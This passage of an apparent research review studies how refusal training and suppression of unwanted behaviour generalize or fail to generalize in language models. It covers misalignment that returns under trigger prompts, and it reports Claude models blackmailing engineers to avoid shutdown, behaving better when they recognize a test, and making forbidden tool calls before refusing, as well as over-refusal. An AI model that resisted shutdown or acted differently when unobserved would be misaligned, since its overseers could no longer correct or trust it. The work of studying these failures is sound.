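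Qiao's analysis also implies that the generalization gradient is a Gaussian rather than Shepard's exponential, except where the response nears its maximum. Below that level, a softmax response grows in proportion to $e^{\rho/\tau}$, where $\rho$ is the cosine similarity between two cues and $\tau$ is a constant. For vectors of length 1 separated by distance $d$, $\rho = 1 - d^2/2$, so the response falls with distance as $e^{-d^2/2\tau}$.

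All this learning takes place within a prompt, and the model's weights never change. Softmax attention can restore the old response because the tokens it was learned from are still in the prompt. After fine-tuning, only the training examples' effect on the weights remains, so these experiments can't show whether refusals or unlearning will fail in the same way.

### Renewal after changes to the weights

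Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, ran a fine-tuning experiment close to the ABA design. They induced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o by training it to write insecure code, then trained it on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless chat responses. Finally, they asked it eight general questions, with and without a system prompt telling it to format its answer as a Python string.

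After 10,000 chat examples, misaligned answers almost disappeared under ordinary prompts. With the coding prompt, they made up 0.41 percent of answers, about ten times the ordinary rate. But that is only about 10 of 2,400 answers, from three training runs with 100 answers per question each. Dubiński and colleagues note that in 2025 MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic also found misalignment that depended on context, in a model later trained on human feedback.

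Mixing the two kinds of data had a much larger effect. After training on a shuffled mixture with 20 percent insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time with the coding prompt and less than 0.4 percent of the time without it. Animal studies suggest a reason, since a shuffled mixture resembles discrimination training, in which the setting shows which response is correct, whereas a long run of chat examples resembles massed extinction. But the comparison is confounded because the first model finished training on harmless data alone, which may have weakened the unwanted behavior in every setting.

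### How a fixed phrase can hide a behavior

Suppose every refusal in a training set follows the system prompt "You are a careful assistant." A model could fit these examples equally well by refusing harmful requests everywhere or by refusing them only when that sentence is present. The second outcome is called conditionalization. In that case, a developer who tests with the same system prompt might see the model refuse 98 percent of harmful requests, while a customer who replaces the prompt might see it refuse 40 percent.

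An unwanted behavior can also become conditional on a phrase in the training prompts, and then a test without that phrase makes suppression appear to have worked. Some developers try to make the behavior conditional on purpose, using inoculation prompting. They add a sentence to the training prompts that requests or excuses the behavior, so that the model is less likely to show it when the sentence is absent.

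Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation on GPT-4.1 with a dataset that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format that the tests also used. Without inoculation, the trained models called themselves Hitler 31 percent of the time. When the researchers added the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training and removed it for testing, most of the models called themselves Hitler in at most 1 percent of answers. When they restored the prompt, the rate rose to nearly 100 percent.

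The persona also often returned under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters," so the models were apparently responding to the words as a cue and not to their meaning. But with a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only under system prompts very close to the original. Results varied widely among copies of a model trained on the same data.

Carpenter and colleagues report that varying the settings and stimuli during extinction reduces renewal. The equivalent for a language model would be to vary the system prompts and formats that accompany its refusals, so that no single phrase predicts when to refuse.

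### From chat to agent work

In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in an otherwise identical scenario had a randomly chosen name instead of Claude, which suggests that the model's good behavior was partly tied to the name.

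Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 agent scenarios much like the tests, in all of which the AI declined to misbehave. This lowered the misbehavior rate only from 22 to 15 percent. The rate fell to about 3 percent when the responses also gave ethical reasons, and to about 1 percent with a larger set of such responses.

Training on 3 million tokens of chat conversations worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of agent scenarios, so chat training can carry over to agent work. In the chat conversations, a user, not the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice. The quality of the responses mattered greatly. Without a final rewrite to match Anthropic's written principles for Claude, the misbehavior rate remained at 19 percent. Training used chat both with and without the rewrite, so a difference in setting can't be the only reason that earlier chat training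 failed.

Kutasov and colleagues also added tool definitions to chats used for reinforcement learning, although the tools didn't help with the requests. This change and more varied system prompts together produced a small but significant improvement on the agent tests. Because they made both changes at once, the experiment can't show how much the tool definitions contributed.

These tests give an AI the chance to misbehave on its own. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote matching chat and tool versions of 384 harmful user requests, such as requests for private patient records, and used fixed rules to identify unsafe tool calls. The last column of the table, derived from their published rates, adds the requests that each model did not refuse in chat.

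| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call if refused in chat | Unsafe tool call if not refused in chat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

A refusal in chat made an unsafe call less likely in every model, so some of the suppression carried over. The risk was about half as high for Llama but only 10 points lower for Qwen.

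Command R called a tool for only 11 percent of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also used tools less often than Llama for harmless requests, so its low rates don't show that its refusals carried over well. Experimenters have to separate unwillingness to do harm from a low chance of doing anything at all, as they do with refusals in a language that a model handles poorly.

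The tool versions also named specific tools, while the chat versions mentioned none, so the wording changed along with the setting. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by using identical prompts. It reports substantially more violations when tools are available, even for prompts that models refused in a text-only setting.

A model can refuse a request and still act on it in the same exchange. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models of the time, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. All six sometimes made a forbidden tool call and then refused in their final message, and 219 such cases occurred even when the system prompt stressed safety. A model that broke a rule against opening patient records but then declined to reveal them would count as one of these cases, even though it still protected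 the patients' privacy from the user.

### Tests of covert behavior

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested whether the effects of reading about well-behaved AIs would carry over to agent tasks. It used a selection of Apollo Research's agent tests for covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately underperforming. The researchers did not train a model to stop acting covertly.

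One copy of a model similar to o4-mini trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, a second trained on the same number of documents about AIs that behave badly, and a third skipped this step. All three then received the same reasoning training, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the first copy behaved best and the second worst. The first and second copies scored about the same on most chat tests, and the three copies' average scores on the agent tests did not differ significantly.

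The effect faded as the tests became less like the documents, but the subject, format and setting all changed together. The decline could be due to the growing difference alone, or to a specific failure to carry over to agent work.

Suppression may also depend on whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, researchers had Claude first judge whether each scenario was a test or real. Claude misbehaved more often when it called the scenario real than when it called it a test. A developer who measures suppression only in recognizable tests could therefore overestimate how well it works elsewhere. The experiment does not prove that recognizing a test caused the better behavior, because the researchers grouped the cases by Claude's own statements, and some scenarios may have both looked more artificial and offered less reason to misbehave.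 OpenAI lists awareness of being tested as something its study did not control for.

### Separating setting from distance

Suppression might weaken under a new system prompt simply because the whole input is less similar to the trained examples. An experimenter could test this with a rewording and a change of system prompt that move the input equally far in the original model's hidden states. If only distance matters, suppression should be the same after either change. If suppression instead falls from 0.90 to 0.70 after the rewording and to 0.30 after the change of system prompt, either the setting has its own effect or the distance measure gives it too little weight. Repeating the comparison with human ratings of similarity would help decide between these explanations.

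To test for renewal, the experimenter could teach a behavior in setting A, suppress it in setting B, and then test for it in A and in a new setting, C, that differs from B as much as A does. If the behavior returns more strongly in A than in C, how much the settings differ from B can't be the reason. Some settings bring out a behavior more than others regardless of training, so half of the copies of the model should learn the behavior in C instead, with A as their new setting.

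For agents, the wording of the request should stay the same while the tools vary. One version would offer no tools, another only irrelevant ones such as a calculator, and a third a tool that could do the harm, such as one that controls a neighbor's door lock. Some of Cartagena and Teixeira's requests describe a goal without naming a tool, so they make sense in all three versions. If suppression weakens when the calculator is added, the agent format itself is responsible, since a calculator can't open the door. If it weakens only when the model can control the lock, the opportunity to act matters more than the format. Harmless requests with the same tools would show how readily each model uses tools at all.

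Testing for conditionalization requires training two copies of a model on the same requests and responses. One copy would see the same system prompt with every refusal, and the other would see a different prompt each time. Both would then be tested with system prompts that neither had seen. If the copies refuse equally often under their own training prompts, but the first refuses less often than the second under the new ones, the first copy's refusals depend partly on its fixed prompt.

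## What inside the model sets the reach of suppression

Training a model to refuse one prompt can also make it refuse another, through the parameters the two prompts share. A developer can estimate the size of this effect before training begins. The estimate is reliable only for a small training step, but it helps explain why models start refusing harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

### The effect of one training step

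The loss on a prompt is a number that falls as the desired response becomes more probable. Suppose a developer trains on prompt A, with a refusal as the desired response, and wants to know how this changes the loss on prompt B. The loss gradient $g_A$ lists how fast the loss on A changes as each parameter increases. It is different from the psychologists' generalization gradient, which is a curve across many stimuli.

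A training step moves the parameters $\theta$ a small distance against $g_A$, and the loss on B changes by each parameter's slope times its movement, added up over all the parameters:

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\, g_A, \qquad \Delta \ell_B \approx g_B \cdot \Delta\theta = -\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and $g_A \cdot g_B$ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. Suppose a model has only two parameters, with $g_A$ = (3, 1) and $g_B$ = (2, −1). The inner product is 5, so a step on A with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the loss on B by about 0.05. A third prompt with gradient (−1, 2) has an inner product of −1 with $g_A$, so the same step raises its loss by about 0.01.

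If the desired response to B is also a refusal, a positive inner product means that learning to refuse A makes the model more likely to refuse B. Unlearning by gradient ascent reverses the step, so the same inner product gives the increase in the model's error on B. The calculation requires no sentence embeddings or human ratings, and if an experimenter does it before suppression training, it doesn't depend on the refusals it is supposed to predict.

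Plotting these inner products against an independent measure of distance would predict the generalization gradient for one training step. Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019) made nearly that plot for image classifiers in *Stiffness*. For pairs of images from the same class, they plotted the cosine between the two images' loss gradients against the distance between the images. The cosine fell with distance, and they used a straight line to estimate where it reached zero. That distance shrank as training went on, so each step helped a smaller neighborhood of images. Hearst and Koresko's pigeons also showed steeper generalization gradients after more training, though the resemblance may be superficial.

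The inner product is the same in both directions, which seems to conflict with the lopsided spread that Mushtaq and colleagues found between cybersecurity and physical safety. But developers usually train until a behavior reaches some level, not for a single step. The effect on B as a share of the effect on A is

$$\frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{g_A \cdot g_A}.$$

If $g_A$ has length 2, $g_B$ has length 1 and their inner product is 0.8, training on A affects B 20 percent as much as it affects A, while training on B affects A 80 percent as much as it affects B. Spread can therefore be unequal even when single steps follow a symmetrical rule.

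### How far the rule holds

The formula leaves out a remainder that grows with the square of the step size. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared the formula's predictions with the actual changes in loss at each step for a small network that reads handwritten digits, and found a correlation of 0.978 over 100 test images. The formula needs changing for optimizers such as Adam, which rescales the movement of each parameter.

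The loss gradients change over a full training run, so Garima and colleagues add up the inner products from many steps, or from copies of the model saved along the way. Using only the first copy means assuming that the relationships between prompts stay fixed.

For fine-tuning, that assumption is sometimes reasonable. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested it on 14 language tasks and found that it often worked when they presented a task as filling in a missing word. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the table of inner products changes during fine-tuning, but its directional structure remains very stable.

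Other results are less encouraging. Jin and Ren found only a very weak link between parameter changes and forgetting. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, researchers repeated fine-tuning runs with the same model and harmless data, changing only the random seed. The rate of compliance with harmful requests differed by a median of 5 percentage points among the repeats, and by as much as 26. A calculation from the original model alone can't predict these differences because they arise from the seed.

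### Why refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rise together

Lu and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to refusal training, building on a framework from *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025). They tracked how likely Qwen2.5 1.5B was to refuse three prompts during training: one about terminating people the user doesn't like, one about eliminating jobs at a company, and one about how hurricanes form. Early and midway through training, the probability of refusal reached about 10 percent even for the hurricane question. Across larger sets of prompts, refusals of harmful requests and of harmless requests that resemble them rose together.

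To explain this, they measured how strongly training on one prompt can alter the output for another. For the first token of a response, the inner product of two loss gradients separates into three parts:

$$g_A \cdot g_B = (p_B - e_B)^{\top} K(B,A)\,(p_A - e_A).$$

Here $p$ lists the model's probability for every possible token, and $e$ is the list that gives the desired token a probability of 1. The table $K$ holds the inner products between the gradients of the individual output scores. It depends on the prompts and the model but not on the desired responses.

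Lu and colleagues estimated the overall size of $K$ for 25 harmful prompts, 25 look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts. It was large between harmful prompts and look-alikes, and ordinary refusal training hardly changed it. This supports their explanation, but the size of $K$ shows only how strong an effect can be, not its direction, so a large $K$ could in principle make the model less likely to refuse a look-alike.

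Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, measured the direction. For each look-alike, they computed one loss gradient with a helpful answer as the desired response, $g_{\text{help}}$, and another with a refusal, $g_{\text{refuse}}$. A step on harmful prompts with average gradient $\bar g$ changes the balance between the two responses by

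$$\Delta\big(\log P_{\text{refuse}} - \log P_{\text{help}}\big) \approx \eta\,(g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}})\cdot \bar g.$$

In Llama 2 7B, the harmful prompts' gradients were more similar to $g_{\text{refuse}}$ than to $g_{\text{help}}$, so refusal training tended to favor refusing the look-alike prompts. Such a training step can make the helpful answer more probable but still less probable relative to the refusal. For example, if the inner products with $g_{\text{refuse}}$ and $g_{\text{help}}$ are 0.6 and 0.2, both responses gain probability, but the refusal gains more.

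The response a model is trained to give also affects how far the training spreads. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compares the loss gradients for different responses without training the model between measurements. A fixed refusal and an arbitrary fixed string produced similarly large gradients that pointed partly in the same direction. Natural responses written for each prompt produced much smaller gradients, nearly at right angles to those for the fixed refusal. This may help explain why training on "Thank you for asking!" caused almost as much over-refusal as training on a stock apology. The fixed and natural responses also differed in length and in how closely they fit the prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repeating the same response across prompts.

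### Contrastive refinement

If harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes are too strongly linked, a developer could weaken the link before teaching the model to refuse. Lu and colleagues do this with Discernment via Contrastive Refinement (DCR). They train the model to make its middle-layer hidden states similar across harmful prompts and different for look-alikes, while keeping later layers frozen. This stage used 500 harmful prompts and 250 look-alikes from XSTest, and ordinary refusal training followed.

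They prove that, under several assumptions, similarity between hidden states sets an upper limit on $K$. They conclude that separating the hidden states must reduce $K$, but $K$ may already be well below the limit, so lowering the limit doesn't guarantee a reduction. Their measurements are better evidence, and show that the link between harmful prompts and look-alikes weakened substantially.

The table compares DCR with refusal training alone and with refusal training that includes the XSTest look-alikes paired with helpful answers. It leaves out XSTest results because those prompts were in the training data.

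| Model | OR-Bench answered: refusal training | With look-alikes added | With DCR | Harmful prompts handled safely: refusal training | With look-alikes added | With DCR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 72% | 69% | 83% | 72% | 77% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34% | 53% | 71% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 59% | 85% | 93% | 91% | 91% |

DCR made all three models answer many more harmless prompts with little or no loss of safety. But Llama's score on a set of science questions fell from 45 to 39 percent, and a judge preferred its answers with DCR to those without it only 46 percent of the time.

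Chen and colleagues' retest was much less favorable to DCR. They used three chat models that already had safety training, whereas Lu and colleagues had started from base models. The models answered more harmless prompts with DCR than with plain fine-tuning in only 7 of 15 comparisons, and DCR lowered safety in all six comparisons on harmful prompts. It did help with OR-Bench's hard prompts in all three models. Plain fine-tuning in this retest also included look-alikes with helpful answers, which made it a stronger baseline.

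Chen and colleagues' own method changes the training steps by finding the ten main directions in the harmful prompts' loss gradients and removing the parts of the look-alikes' gradients that lie along them. Those parts can make a refusal more likely even when the desired response is a helpful answer. In Llama 2 7B, this raised the answer rate on OR-Bench's hard prompts from 66 to 72 percent, and adding their contrastive stage raised it to 77 percent.

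### A model with three features

A very small model shows how training examples could determine which features of a prompt lead to refusal. Describe each prompt by whether it has harmful intent, alarming words and the form of a question, writing 1 for yes and 0 for no. The refusal score is a weighted sum, $s = w \cdot x$, where $x$ holds the three features and $w$ their weights. The delta rule changes the weights in proportion to the error:

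$$\Delta w = \eta\,(t - w \cdot x)\,x,$$

where $t$ is the target, 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer. This is the rule for a small training step when the loss is half the squared error.

All the weights start at zero, and the only training example is a harmful question with alarming words, (1, 1, 1). The three features are always present together, so their weights grow equally until each is 1/3 and the score is 1. A harmless look-alike, (0, 1, 1), then scores 2/3, while a translation that shares only the harmful intent, (1, 0, 0), scores 1/3. Suppression has therefore spread more to the harmless look-alike than to the harmful translation.

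Next, suppose we add the look-alike as a contrast example with a target of 0. Each training step on it lowers the weights for alarming words and question form, which also lowers the harmful question's score. Further training on the harmful question raises all three weights to bring its score back up. As the two examples alternate, the weight for intent approaches 1 and the other two approach 0. The table shows the final scores, and the scores when we add an ordinary harmless question instead.

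| Test prompt | Features | Harmful question only | With ordinary question added | With look-alike added |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful question | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless look-alike | (0, 1, 1) | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Ordinary question | (0, 0, 1) | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Translation sharing only intent | (1, 0, 0) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1 |

The ordinary question helps only a little with the look-alike, much as general harmless examples did in López-Ávila and colleagues' experiment. The last row is an untested prediction. It implies that training a model to answer harmless look-alikes in English should make it refuse harmful requests more often in a language with no suppression training.

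To test this, an experimenter could train two copies of a model to refuse the same harmful requests in English. One copy's training would include harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones, and the other's would include the same number of ordinary harmless requests. Once both copies refused the harmful English requests equally often, the experimenter would compare how often they refused harmful requests in a language left out of this training. The experimenter would also test harmless prompts in that language to see whether any increase in refusals was limited to harmful requests.

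The prediction assumes that the model represents harmful intent in the same way in both languages. If the translation activates the intent feature at half strength, its final score is 0.5 instead of 1. Features can also have unequal values before training. If alarming words have a value of 2 instead of 1, training on the harmful question alone gives the look-alike a score of 0.83 and the translation a score of 0.17.

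The example also shows the limits of a single distance measure. Suppose distance is the number of features that differ from the trained request. After training on the harmful question alone, the scores fall in a straight line, from 1 to 0.67 to 0.33, rather than along Shepard's exponential curve. Adding the contrast example changes which features matter, so the look-alike scores 0 and the translation scores 1, even though by this count the look-alike is at distance 1 and the translation at distance 2. The lock-picking prompts require the same kind of change.

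### The link to Rescorla and Wagner

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed the same kind of rule for animal learning in 1972. In their model, the cues present on a trial jointly predict the outcome, and each cue's strength changes in proportion to the error of that joint prediction. Earlier models had adjusted each cue's strength based only on its current value.

Because the cues share one error, what an animal already knows can prevent it from learning about a new cue, an effect called blocking. The same thing happens in the three-feature model if it starts with a weight of 1 on alarming words and 0 on the other features. The harmful question already scores 1, so training on it changes nothing, and the translation still scores 0. Similarly, a language model that already refuses because of alarming words might learn little about intent from more refusals of alarming requests. Harmful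 requests without such words would still produce an error it could learn from.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule overwrites old associations, so it can't explain why an extinguished response returns after a delay, or why animals relearn it faster than they first learned it. Language models can also retain knowledge that their answers no longer show, as the probes trained after forgetting have shown, and three weights can't represent such hidden knowledge.

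### One refusal direction and several kinds of harm

The features that lead a language model to refuse are patterns in its hidden states. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) identified a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Adding this direction to the hidden states made the models refuse harmless requests, including one for three health benefits of yoga. Others later tested the direction across languages.

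One direction may have so much influence partly because the training data is repetitive. When every refusal begins with the same token, every loss gradient contains the same push toward that token. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) found that repeated openings concentrated the gradients, and the resulting changes in hidden states, in a few directions, while more varied openings spread them out. The experiments used one model with a billion parameters, but Chen and colleagues also found highly concentrated gradients for harmful prompts in Llama 2 7B.

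A model can have a shared direction for refusal and still represent harm in more than one way. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, separated the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. Some features influenced refusals across all seven kinds of harm they studied, while others were specific to certain kinds. Suppressing the specific features reduced the activity of the shared ones by 48 percent in Gemma and 51 percent in Llama, while suppressing random features reduced it by 5 and 19 percent. The specific features therefore seem to influence refusal partly by activating a shared mechanism.

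*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* adds evidence from 11 categories of harm. When the researchers added the signal specific to one category at one layer, the general harm signal usually became stronger in later layers, even though the two signals were at right angles where they added it. Two kinds of harm can be distinct early in the model and still lead to the same response. This could help explain why refusals trained on one category spread to others.

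However, recognizing harm is distinct from refusing. In Qwen2.5 7B, adding the specific signal for hate and harassment made the model call harmless instructions harmful 61 percentage points more often, but made it refuse only 1 percent of them. Adding the signal for illegal activity raised judgments of harm by only 5 points, yet made the model refuse 7 percent of the time. Training a model to recognize harm better may therefore do little for suppression unless it also strengthens the connection between recognition and refusal.

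<!-- Note to the editor: concept ablation fine-tuning is left out. The researcher's tool marked that paper "not to be used", and it is unclear whether the mark covers the whole work. The conclusion should not refer to it unless this is cleared. -->
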